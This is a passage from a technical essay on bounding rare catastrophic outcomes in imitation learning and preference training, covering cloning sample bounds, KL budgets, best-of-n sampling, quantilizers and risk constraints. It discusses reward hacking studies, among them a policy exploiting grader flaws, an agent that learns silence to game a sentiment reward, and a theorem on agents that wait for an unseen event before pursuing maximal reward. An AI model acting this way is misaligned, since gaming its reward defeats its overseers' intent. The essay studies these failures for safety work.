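| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 nats | 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 nats | 40 million |

For these events alone, the same argument without the square roots removes the factor of 2. The average of Q/P over the demonstrator's episodes is at most 1 − q, so q is at most log(|Π|/δ)/n, and 20 million demonstrations are enough to keep q below one in a million.

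Cloning copies the demonstrator's accidents and may add to them. If the demonstrator causes an event with a small probability p and the imitator causes it with probability q, then √q ≤ √p + D, where D is the Hellinger distance between their distributions. When p and D² are both one in a million, q can be as high as four in a million.

A better algorithm still generally needs about 1/q demonstrations. Suppose two policies differ only in a road condition that occurs on one trip in a million, and one of them is catastrophic there. There is a 37% chance that a million recorded trips don't include that condition, in which case the recordings contain no information about which policy is the driver's. Foster and colleagues prove a related lower bound on average return: in some tasks with H steps, every algorithm falls short of the demonstrator by at least a constant times H/n, even if it can query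 the demonstrator during training.

### When the assumptions fail

The value of 20 corresponds to about 24 million candidate policies at 95% confidence, which is very few for a neural network. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2^(16 billion) settings, which makes log |Π| about 11 billion. With this count, the bound would require around 2 × 10¹⁶ demonstrations to reach one in a million. Foster and colleagues also treat infinite classes by counting only policies that differ appreciably. For a linear class with k parameters, the squared distance is then about k/n, apart from logarithmic factors. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. A large network may learn from much less data, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

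The bound also requires the demonstrator's policy to be in the class and the training to find the exact maximum. Without these assumptions, the general theorem for a finite class is

D² ≤ 6 log(2|Π|/δ)/n + 2 log(1 + χ²) + 2ε.

Here χ² measures how far the best policy in the class is from the demonstrator, and ε is how far training stops below the highest possible average log-likelihood per episode. Getting the first term alone down to one in a million now takes about 124 million demonstrations, and more data does not reduce the other two terms. If training stops 0.001 nats per episode short, the bound can't go below 0.2%, so it can't rule out a van that hits somebody on one trip in a thousand.

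*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies models that can't represent the demonstrator exactly. It proves that a learner with unlimited computation can keep the resulting errors from growing over a long sequence, but that efficient algorithms can do so only partly. If the demonstrator is unrestricted, copying it can be impossible even when the task is trivial. In an example from *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), every question has two answers, 0 and 1, and both are correct. The demonstrator may choose between them in any way on each question. If there are twice as many questions as demonstrations, no learner can match those choices on the questions it hasn't seen, yet every learner answers correctly. A close match is sufficient for avoiding the demonstrator's forbidden actions, but this example shows that it isn't always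 necessary.

The theorem also assumes that the policy will run in the same environment the recordings came from, with the same mix of starting conditions and the same responses to each action. For example, if the recordings show driving on summer roads, the theorem gives no bound for driving on ice.

Human demonstrators also make slips that engineers don't want to copy. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model a demonstrator who acts well with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The learner has to match how the demonstrator would perform without the slips. If it has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow like 1/(1 − η)^H, where H is the number of steps per episode. With slips in 1% of steps and 1,000 steps per episode, only about one episode in 23,000 contains no slip,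 and the data requirement grows by a similar factor. This exponential growth disappears if the learner can act and ask the noisy demonstrator what to do in each state it reaches. When the underlying demonstrator is deterministic and the noise is limited, the number of rounds need not depend explicitly on episode length.

### Compounding errors

Long before these results, Ross and Bagnell analyzed what happens when a cloned policy makes a mistake and reaches a state that the recordings don't cover. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in the demonstrator's states, and an episode has T steps. The policy leaves the demonstrator's path in at most a fraction Tε of episodes, but it may then err at every remaining step, so the expected number of errors can grow in proportion to T²ε. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a million, the policy leaves the path in about one episode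 in a thousand. If it then errs at every remaining step, it makes about 500 errors on average in those episodes. The mean over all episodes is only half an error, but all the errors occur in the few episodes where the policy leaves the path.

This analysis seems to conflict with a bound that has no T in it. Foster and colleagues explain the difference by counting episodes with any disagreement rather than errors at each step. If a deterministic demonstrator and the policy choose actions side by side in the same environment, they are in the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever one is in control. We can therefore use the recordings to measure the disagreement that will occur in deployment. With the logarithmic loss, the shortfall in expected return is at most 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n, where R is the largest possible return from an episode.

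Episode length can still matter through R, which grows with the number of steps if each step has its own reward. It can also matter through |Π|, because log |Π| grows with the number of steps if the policy has separate parameters for each step. In that case, the older quadratic dependence returns. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, still warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success when a robot acts, because its mistakes can take it to states outside the demonstrations.

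DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, tackles this problem by collecting new data. The learner acts, the demonstrator labels each state the learner reaches with the right action, and engineers retrain the policy on the enlarged dataset. Its guarantee is useful when the demonstrator can recover from mistakes. The shortfall scales with μT log |Π|/n, where μ is the most that one wrong action can reduce the demonstrator's future return. μ is small for a missed turning but can be as large as R for hitting a pedestrian, because no later action undoes the damage. The method also lets an unfinished policy act during training, so engineers need a simulator, a safety driver or some other protection.

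### Actions that are never exactly right

A van trained by imitation will almost never choose exactly the same steering angle as its demonstrator, whereas a chatbot can choose exactly the same token. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the difference with a simple problem. From n exact samples of a function whose slope is at most 1, a learner can reduce its error to about 1/n, yet the probability that its prediction is exactly right can remain zero. If two deterministic policies always choose different actions, the Hellinger distance between them is at its maximum, even if the actions differ by only a thousandth of a degree, so the bound for discrete actions gives no useful guarantee.

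Small differences can also grow. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the environment is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance fade exponentially, and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. In each task, the demonstrator's cost is zero with probability one. But for any algorithm that learns only from the recordings and returns a similarly simple policy, there is a task in the family where the imitator has at least a fixed probability of a cost proportional to

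min(1.05^H e_n, c).

Here e_n is the order of the smallest action error a learner can guarantee on the demonstrator's states, and c is a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 2.3 million after 300. More demonstrations reduce the size of the cost but not the fixed probability. A policy can therefore have a tiny training error and still often fail at a task the demonstrator always performs perfectly.

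The construction uses two possible environments, each with its own demonstrator, and doing nothing would be safe in both. Each demonstrator's corrections keep its own environment stable but would destabilize the other, and the recordings look the same in the directions that would distinguish the environments. A learner that copies the visible behavior with a simple policy has to commit to a response in the unseen direction, and in at least one environment that response amplifies errors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the environment itself is unstable, errors can grow exponentially under every algorithm that uses only recordings, including those that return complex policies.

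These are worst cases, and changes to the policy or the data can prevent them. In Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*,

 one remedy is to have the policy choose a sequence of actions and carry it out without looking at the state in between. In a stable environment, this breaks the feedback loop that amplifies errors. Where the environment is not stable by itself, engineers can add random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the data include corrections of small deviations. Neither remedy requires repeated questions to the demonstrator. The resulting guarantees limit the mean squared deviation from the demonstrator's path, so a claim about rare large deviations still has to go through Markov's inequality.

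Engineers can also divide steering angles and forces into a finite set of bins and treat each bin as a token. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that errors with this method grow only polynomially with episode length if the environment is stable and the policy responds smoothly to changes in state. Rounding to the nearest bin adds an error that more demonstrations can't remove, so reaching a failure rate of one in a million may require finer bins as well as more data.

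### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, replace the single best policy with a cautious combination of many. Their imitator can ask the demonstrator to act at any time, and it never needs to restart the environment. It starts with a finite or countable list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and repeats the following steps:

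1. It updates the probability of each model by Bayes' rule, using only actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the models by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

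Suppose a pedestrian is near the curb and the imitator has kept two models of the driver. One gives a probability of 0.9 to slowing down and 0.1 to keeping speed, and the other gives 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator slows down by itself with probability 0.7, keeps its speed with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.2. If a third model gave slowing down a probability of 1, the imitator would never keep its speed without asking.

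Let w be the prior probability of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model stays among the kept models forever. As long as it does, the imitator never independently takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. So any event the demonstrator never causes has probability at most α/w over the whole run, not just per episode. This holds only if the environment reacts the same way to an action whoever chooses it.

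Events that the demonstrator sometimes causes are harder to limit. If the first model in the example is the true one, the driver keeps speed with probability 0.1. The imitator keeps speed on its own with probability 0.1, and the driver keeps speed in a tenth of the cases where the imitator asks, which brings the total to 0.12. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ, an action can be up to 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator, and these factors multiply over a long run.

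Let B be an event with probability p under the demonstrator during the first t steps, and let |A| be the number of available actions. The theorem limits the probability that B happens while the true model stays among those kept. With s = |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12), this probability is at most

t²s / [log(t²s/(27p)) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3)s^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³.

The bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. Even in a favorable case with two actions, 1,000 steps, w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, it falls below 1 only if p is less than about 10^(−4,300). The bound is evidence that such a guarantee is possible in principle, but it is too weak to usefully limit one-in-a-million accidents.

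Cohen and colleagues also bound the KL divergence from the imitator to the demonstrator. KL penalties in preference training use this direction, which is the reverse of the one in maximum likelihood. The bound grows more slowly than the number of steps.

The guarantee on questions is also numerically weak. The expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is at most s, so the imitator asks less and less often, though possibly forever. If w is 0.001, getting α/w down to one in a million requires an α of 10⁻⁹, and with two actions s is then about 5 × 10³¹. The bound would still hold if the imitator asked a question at every step for longer than any machine could run. Since α has to be smaller than w, s grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w, while the corresponding term for ordinary cloning grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies.

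Actual performance can be far better than the bound. Cohen and colleagues simulated an employee who chooses restaurant features for three demanding clients, with about half a million possible models of the employee and α = 10⁻¹⁴. A client would quit if the recommendations became clear evidence of the wrong tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator queried the employee an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. For one combination of features, the kept models gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. With equal prior probabilities, the theorem's limit for this example would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

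The restaurant models were simple enough for a computer to update separately for each client and feature. A general list of models, such as all programs that run in linear time, would require far too much computation. The demonstrator must also be available whenever the imitator asks, which is easier to arrange when recommending a restaurant than when a van is approaching a crossing. Designers also have to choose α without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for doing so.

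Above all, the list must contain the true demonstrator. The imitator asks when its models' predictions differ, and it cannot detect that all of them are wrong. If every model on the list wrongly predicts that the driver will keep going on black ice, the imitator will keep going without asking.

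## Analysis of expected reward learned from raters' comparisons

Preference training usually starts from a model trained by behavior cloning and deliberately moves away from it. The theorems about cloning apply only to the model before preference training. Afterwards, the probability of a rare catastrophe depends on the score the reward model gives it and on the penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

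### From comparisons to a reweighted reference policy

The logistic rule for raters' choices in the first section is the Bradley–Terry model. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) applies it with a single true reward r, so that for two responses, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x,

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Engineers fit a network for r by maximum likelihood. Only differences between responses to the same prompt enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. They then look for the policy π that maximizes

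E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the price of each nat of divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most implementations use such a penalty as of 2026, although *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent models omit it.

The objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use as their starting point:

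π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, which confirms the solution. Z(x) cancels in the ratio of the probabilities of two responses to the same prompt, so training multiplies that ratio by e^(difference in score/β), as *GARDO* (2025) points out for image generators.

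### Catastrophes the reward model knows and those it does not

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy recommends a fatal dose of a painkiller once in a million responses. If the reward model scores this advice one point below an ordinary answer, the optimal policy reduces its probability relative to ordinary answers by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, to one in 22 billion. A one-point gap is small, since it means raters choose the ordinary answer only 73% of the time. Maximizing average reward can therefore suppress a catastrophe that the reward model scores correctly. But the probability never reaches zero, so the optimal policy satisfies an almost-sure constraint only if the reference policy already does.

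If the reward model was not trained on examples of fatal advice, its score for that advice depends on what the advice resembles. A fatal recommendation may be as fluent and confident as a good answer. Its probability stays at about one in a million if it scores the same as ordinary answers, but rises to 2.2% if it scores one point higher.

Engineers can reduce this risk by training the reward model to give low scores to unfamiliar responses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained with such a reward model had a win rate of 36.0% with a KL penalty and 40.8% without one, even though removing the penalty raised its divergence from 11.6 to 114. The policy therefore stayed good on average without the penalty, but these win rates are too coarse to detect a change in one response in a million.

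### The defense of expected utility

A defender of averaging can reply that the van example in the first section depended on the wrong penalties. A maker who finds the van unacceptable must think a collision is worse than 1,000 harsh brakings. If the penalty for a collision is a million points, the van's mean penalty is 1,000, which is enough to rule it out without any constraint.

A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern supports this argument. They proved that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency axioms, some utility function exists for which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function can include risk aversion. *QUOTA* (2018) notes that classic risk-sensitive reinforcement learning passes returns through a utility function before averaging them.

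If the utilities are correct, a constraint either changes nothing or forces engineers to accept a policy with lower expected utility. It also treats nearly identical policies very differently. At a tolerance of 0.01%, reducing the collision rate from 0.0101% to 0.0099% makes a policy acceptable, but reducing it further to zero makes no difference under the constraint. Hardly anyone follows an almost-sure constraint in daily life, since people accept a small risk of death when they drive to buy milk.

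In *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016) argue that when a decision is made only once, it can make more sense to secure a satisfactory result with high probability than to maximize the average. They instead maximize a quantile, such as the level of satisfaction that 99% of customers reach. A quantile requires only a ranking of outcomes, which comparisons can provide. But the 99% level would be unaffected by the van's collisions, because they happen on only 0.1% of trips.

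### What comparisons reveal about magnitude

The defense is hard to fault if the utilities are correct, but comparisons are a poor way to measure them. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 10 points means raters choose the worse response once in 22,000 comparisons, and a gap of 20 points means once in 485 million. Suppose raters compare fatal advice with sound advice 1,000 times and always choose the sound advice. The rate of wrong choices is then at most about 0.3% by the 3/n rule, so the gap is at least 5.8 points, but these comparisons can't show whether it is 6 or 6,000.

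How often raters choose one response over another also reflects how much they agree rather than how much the difference matters. Raters may unanimously prefer a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with a typo, and just as unanimously prefer an answer that gives a safe dose to one that gives a fatal dose. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method would measure importance by asking raters about gambles, such as whether slightly better answers for everybody are worth a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone, but raters normally compare individual responses.

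Underestimating the gap does little harm when the policy can avoid the bad response. At β = 0.1, a gap of 5.8 points reduces that response's relative probability by a factor of e^58. The size of the gap matters when an otherwise useful response might cause harm. If a piece of advice kills one reader in 10,000, a true gap of 1,000 points should lower its score by 0.1. A gap of 5.8 lowers it by only 0.0006, which a slightly friendlier tone could outweigh.

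In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show experimentally that reward magnitudes can affect training even when the ranking stays the same. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a small reward model's scores, either unchanged or raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power with their signs preserved. These transformations do not change which response wins any comparison. A stronger reward model, not used in training, graded the results. With a KL penalty and the transformed scores, the grades first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference.

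Rare outcomes also seldom appear in comparisons. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses. If one response in a million is catastrophic, the dataset has an 82% chance of containing none. Engineers can write such responses themselves or train a separate cost model, but either way they have to anticipate the catastrophe.

Finally, the model assumes a single reward, but raters differ. Suppose that 90% of raters find a dosage recommendation 2 points better than a refusal, while the other 10% are pharmacists who recognize it as fatal and rate it 1,000 points worse. Averaged over all raters, the recommendation is about 98 points worse than the refusal. But it wins 79% of comparisons, so its fitted reward is 1.3 points higher than the refusal's.

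### How far a KL budget lets a rare event grow

If the reward model overrates a catastrophe, the KL penalty is the remaining protection. Let p be the probability of the event under the reference policy and q its probability after training. Sorting all responses into two groups, those in which the event happens and those in which it does not, cannot increase the divergence between the policies. Therefore

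KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The two sides are equal if training multiplies the probability of every response in a group by the same factor. For p = one in a million and q = 1.2%, the first term is about 0.11 and the second about −0.01, so a budget of 0.1 nats lets the event become about 12,000 times as likely. The table gives the highest possible probability under other budgets.

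| KL budget | Event starts at 1 in a million | Event starts at 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% |

A safer reference policy helps little, because the final probability depends on p only through its logarithm. Making the event 1,000 times rarer at the start reduces the final probability by about half in one of the four rows and by less than half in the other three.

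In practice, engineers average the divergence over prompts, so training can also concentrate it on a few of them. Making a one-in-a-million response certain requires a divergence of 13.8 nats, so an average limit of 0.1 nats allows this on up to 0.7% of prompts.

These figures are upper limits, and a policy reaches them only if the reward is higher for the event than for ordinary answers. The difference need not be large, since 0.94 points is enough to reach 1.2% when β = 0.1.

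Reducing the budget can also prevent useful learning. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without regularization exploited flaws in its grader in 49.8% of cases. A strong KL penalty suppressed this exploitation but also kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) likewise reports that often no single penalty strength both prevented such exploitation and allowed the improvement a correct reward would have produced.

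*CARE-RFT* (2026) makes what looks like the opposite complaint, that the KL penalty is too severe on words that are unlikely under the reference policy, though new reasoning strategies may need them. Both complaints follow from the term q log(q/p). The logarithm is large for anything the reference policy rarely does, so doing it regularly incurs a large penalty, while doing it in one episode in a hundred incurs about a hundredth of that penalty.

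### Caps on the ratio of probabilities

A limit on the ratio q/p controls rare events directly. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that theoretical analyses of preference training often assume such a limit. The exact optimum of the KL objective satisfies one if rewards are bounded. For rewards between −R and R, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that the optimum's divergence is at most 2R/β, and the formula for π* implies that no probability grows by more than a factor of e^(2R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, however, this factor is about 485 million.

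Best-of-n sampling gives a much smaller cap. The system draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. A catastrophe can come out only if at least one of the n draws contains it, so

q ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np.

Best-of-n sampling makes any event at most n times as likely as it is under the base model, even if the reward model scores catastrophes highest. With n = 100, a one-in-a-million event stays below one in 10,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that the method's KL divergence from the base model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats here. A policy constrained only to stay within 3.6 nats of the base model could raise the same event's probability to about 31%. However, best-of-n has to generate 100 responses for each one it returns, and it can still lower average quality when the reward is wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) develops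 a more cautious sampling rule to address the loss of quality.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* applies the same idea to decisions in general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) explains that it ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a human might take. Each action in that top fraction becomes at most 1/f times as likely as under the trusted distribution, and the rest get probability zero. With f = 0.1, no event can become more than 10 times as likely, and the mean of any nonnegative loss can grow at most tenfold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, which is very likely safe. A maximizer with a flawed criterion, by contrast, might choose only among bad apples.

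Among policies that satisfy a given cap, quantilizing also achieves the highest expected stated utility. Shifting probability from a lower-ranked action to a higher-ranked one raises the expected utility, so the best policy puts as much probability on the top-ranked actions as the cap allows. The forum post *When to use quantilization* describes the result as a frontier between utility and guaranteed safety.

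According to *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how far the stated utility can underestimate an action's true value. Unforeseen catastrophes fit this condition because they make the true value lower than the stated one. If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation has a guarantee. In Carey's three simulated tasks, quantilizers did better than systems that maximized the flawed reward, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one.

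Caps also weaken over repeated decisions. If a system quantilizes each of six decisions separately with f = 0.1, a catastrophe that requires a particular choice in all six can become a million times as likely. Applying the cap to whole episodes avoids this, but the system must then plan or generate complete episodes before choosing. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for repeated decisions, under an assumption about how costs at different times relate.

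### A penalty toward a learned imitator

All of these limits are relative to the reference policy, which only imitates people. A trained policy can be close to the reference, and the reference close to the people it imitates, without the trained policy being close to those people. Suppose that a demonstrator never gives fatal advice and a cloned model gives it once in a million responses. The clone is then only a millionth of a nat from the demonstrator, yet a further 0.1 nats of preference training can raise the rate of fatal advice to 1.2%.

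Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this problem can persist however much data the imitator has. Their reference policy is an ideal Bayesian imitator, which combines all computable models of the demonstrator and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each model, the combination contains another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and then predicts that the demonstrator will pursue maximal reward. Both models fit the recordings equally well, because the event is not in them. If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the second model has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. An agent can therefore wait for such an event and then pursue nearly maximal reward, with a total KL divergence from the reference policy of roughly Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

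Δ is small if both the reward function and the event are simple to describe, and it doesn't depend on how long the agent continues or how safe the demonstrator was. More data helps only because more of the simple events will have already happened. The complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that a policy can earn high reward while diverging little from the imitator. This is dangerous only if near-maximal reward is harmful and the agent is capable of finding the policy. The ideal imitator is impossible to compute, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher and was rewarded for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. Over each 256-token conversation, its divergence from the original model could not exceed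 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, because the original model also predicts more silence once a conversation has a few silent turns. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time.

As judge, GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. The result shows why the budget for a whole episode matters more than the budget per token, although silence is not a catastrophe. Ten nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token, but it is enough for an agent to always produce an episode whose original probability was one in 22,000.

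The proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's earlier work as the reference policy, if a practical version can be built for language models. As long as the true demonstrator remains among the imitator's models, limiting a policy's KL divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator. Ordinary networks can also err in the other direction. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that reference policies became overconfident away from the demonstrations, which made training unstable.

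### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when a KL penalty can make up for errors in the reward. They write the learned reward as the true utility plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high mean reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. When the error causes the heavy tail, these policies may be no more useful than the reference.

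For example, suppose the reward under the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least about 10 to the mean, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least about 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The more extreme the reward, the fewer episodes have to change to raise the mean by the same amount. In the second case, 99,999 episodes in 100,000 are like the reference policy's, so a modest sample would show nothing unusual.

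When the reward has light tails, a small divergence allows only a small change in mean reward. If the error is also independent of the true utility, and that utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the mean utility without limit. This result is again about a mean, and the growth from one in a million to 1.2% is possible whatever the shape of the reward's tail.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which looked mostly light-tailed, and searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of responses would have raised the mean reward by less than 0.03. It would also have added about 13 nats of KL divergence from the reference model, because that model was almost certain never to write the sequence. Raising the frequency of an answer from one in a million to 1% adds only 0.08 nats. A KL penalty therefore protects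 well against gibberish but much less well against bad answers that the reference model occasionally gives.

In practice, the error is unlikely to be independent of the goal, since the responses that a reward model overrates may be bad for related reasons. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and models optimization as selecting outcomes whose measured score exceeds a rising threshold. When goal and error follow a joint normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still improves, whatever their correlation. But the paper constructs a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany low true value, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. A somewhat lighter tail makes the decline faster there, so the harm from optimization does not depend on tail thickness alone.

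One response is to replace KL with a divergence that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. The *Rényi divergence* of order α is

D_α = log E_ref[(π/π_ref)^α] / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity. With a budget of 0.1, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to 1.2% under KL, about 0.03% at order 2, and only 1.1 in a million at infinite order. Order 2 corresponds to the chi-squared divergence. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures can guarantee an improvement in the unknown true reward, but this guarantee is also about the average.

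Zhang and colleagues prove that for any order above 1, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds the increase in mean reward when the tail falls at least as fast as e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This result covers many heavy tails but not the 1/t³ example. In their experiment with transformed scores, the stronger model's grades generally rose and then leveled off with Rényi orders from 2 to 10, without the collapse they had seen under KL. Each evaluation used 128 prompts, enough to detect a collapse in average quality but not a failure that occurs in one response in 10,000.

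## The mathematics of constraints on averages, tails and single episodes

A KL penalty limits how far training can move a policy from its reference, but it does not directly limit an episode's cost. Engineers who can measure or model that cost can add a limit on it to the training problem. Stricter limits require different algorithms and more knowledge of the system.

### Which limits imply which

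Let C be the cost of an episode, L the limit above which the episode is a catastrophe, and α a small fraction such as 1%. With the same L throughout, the five constraints from the first section are:

- expected constraint: E[C] ≤ L
- CVaR constraint: CVaR_α(C) ≤ L, where CVaR_α is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes
- chance constraint: P(C > L) ≤ α
- almost-sure constraint: P(C > L) = 0
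- worst-case constraint: C ≤ L for every disturbance in a set U

A worst-case constraint implies the almost-sure constraint if disturbances fall inside U with probability one, and the chance constraint if they do so with probability 1 − α. An almost-sure constraint implies the CVaR constraint, because if costs never exceed L, the mean cost of the worst episodes cannot exceed L either. A CVaR constraint implies the expected constraint, because the mean cost of the worst episodes is at least as high as the mean cost of all episodes.

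Limiting CVaR to L also implies the chance constraint. If more than a fraction α of episodes had costs above L, the worst fraction α would all be such episodes, so their mean cost would exceed L. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) expresses this through *value at risk*, the smallest number that the cost exceeds in at most a fraction α of episodes. The chance constraint is a limit on value at risk, and CVaR is never smaller than value at risk.

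None of these implications works in reverse. In particular, a chance constraint does not limit the cost of the violations it allows, whereas a CVaR constraint does. If costs are nonnegative, a CVaR constraint limits the share of episodes that cost x or more to αL/x, for any x above L. With L = 10 and α = 1%, a van whose collisions cost 1,000 could have at most one collision in 10,000 trips, while the chance constraint would allow 100. A chance constraint limits CVaR only if costs have a known maximum M. If a fraction p ≤ α of episodes cost more than L, then CVaR_α is at most L + (p/α)(M − L).

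*Entropic risk* replaces the mean cost with the logarithm of a mean exponential:

ρ_b(C) = (1/b) log E[e^(bC)].

A larger b gives more weight to high-cost episodes. Every trip by the human driver has a cost of 1, so the driver's entropic risk is 1 for every b. The van that has a collision on one trip in a thousand has an entropic risk of 1.7 at b = 0.001, 314 at b = 0.01 and 931 at b = 0.1. As b increases, the van's risk rises from its mean cost of 1 toward its largest cost of 1,000.

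An entropic risk of at most L implies a mean of at most L, but it implies the CVaR constraint only with a margin:

if ρ_b(C) ≤ L − log(1/α)/b, then CVaR_α(C) ≤ L.

The proof averages e^(bC) over the worst fraction α of episodes. That average is at most E[e^(bC)]/α, and it is at least e^(b·CVaR) because the exponential function is convex. For L = 10 and α = 1%, the margin is 4.6/b, so a nonnegative cost can meet the condition only if b is at least 0.46. A heavy-tailed cost has infinite entropic risk for every b, so it cannot meet any entropic limit.

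*First-order stochastic dominance* compares the whole cost distribution with that of a reference policy. It requires

P(C > x) ≤ P(C_ref > x) for every x.

A policy that passes the dominance test has a mean, an entropic risk at every b and a CVaR at every α no higher than the reference policy's, and it exceeds any given limit no more often than the reference policy does. The test is relative, so if the reference policy gives fatal advice once in a million responses, the new policy may do so too. When the human driver is the reference, dominance is equivalent to an almost-sure limit of 1.

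Dominance is also stricter than requiring the new policy's CVaR to be no higher than the reference policy's at every level. If the reference policy's cost is 0 or 2 with equal probability and the new policy's cost is always 1, the new policy meets the CVaR requirement. It fails dominance because its cost exceeds 0 with probability 1, compared with 1/2 for the reference policy.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, relax dominance so that a language model can be trained with it. Let Q(u) be the cost at quantile u, so that Q(0.5) is the median. They require

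∫ (Q_ref(u) − Q(u))⁺ du ≥ κ,

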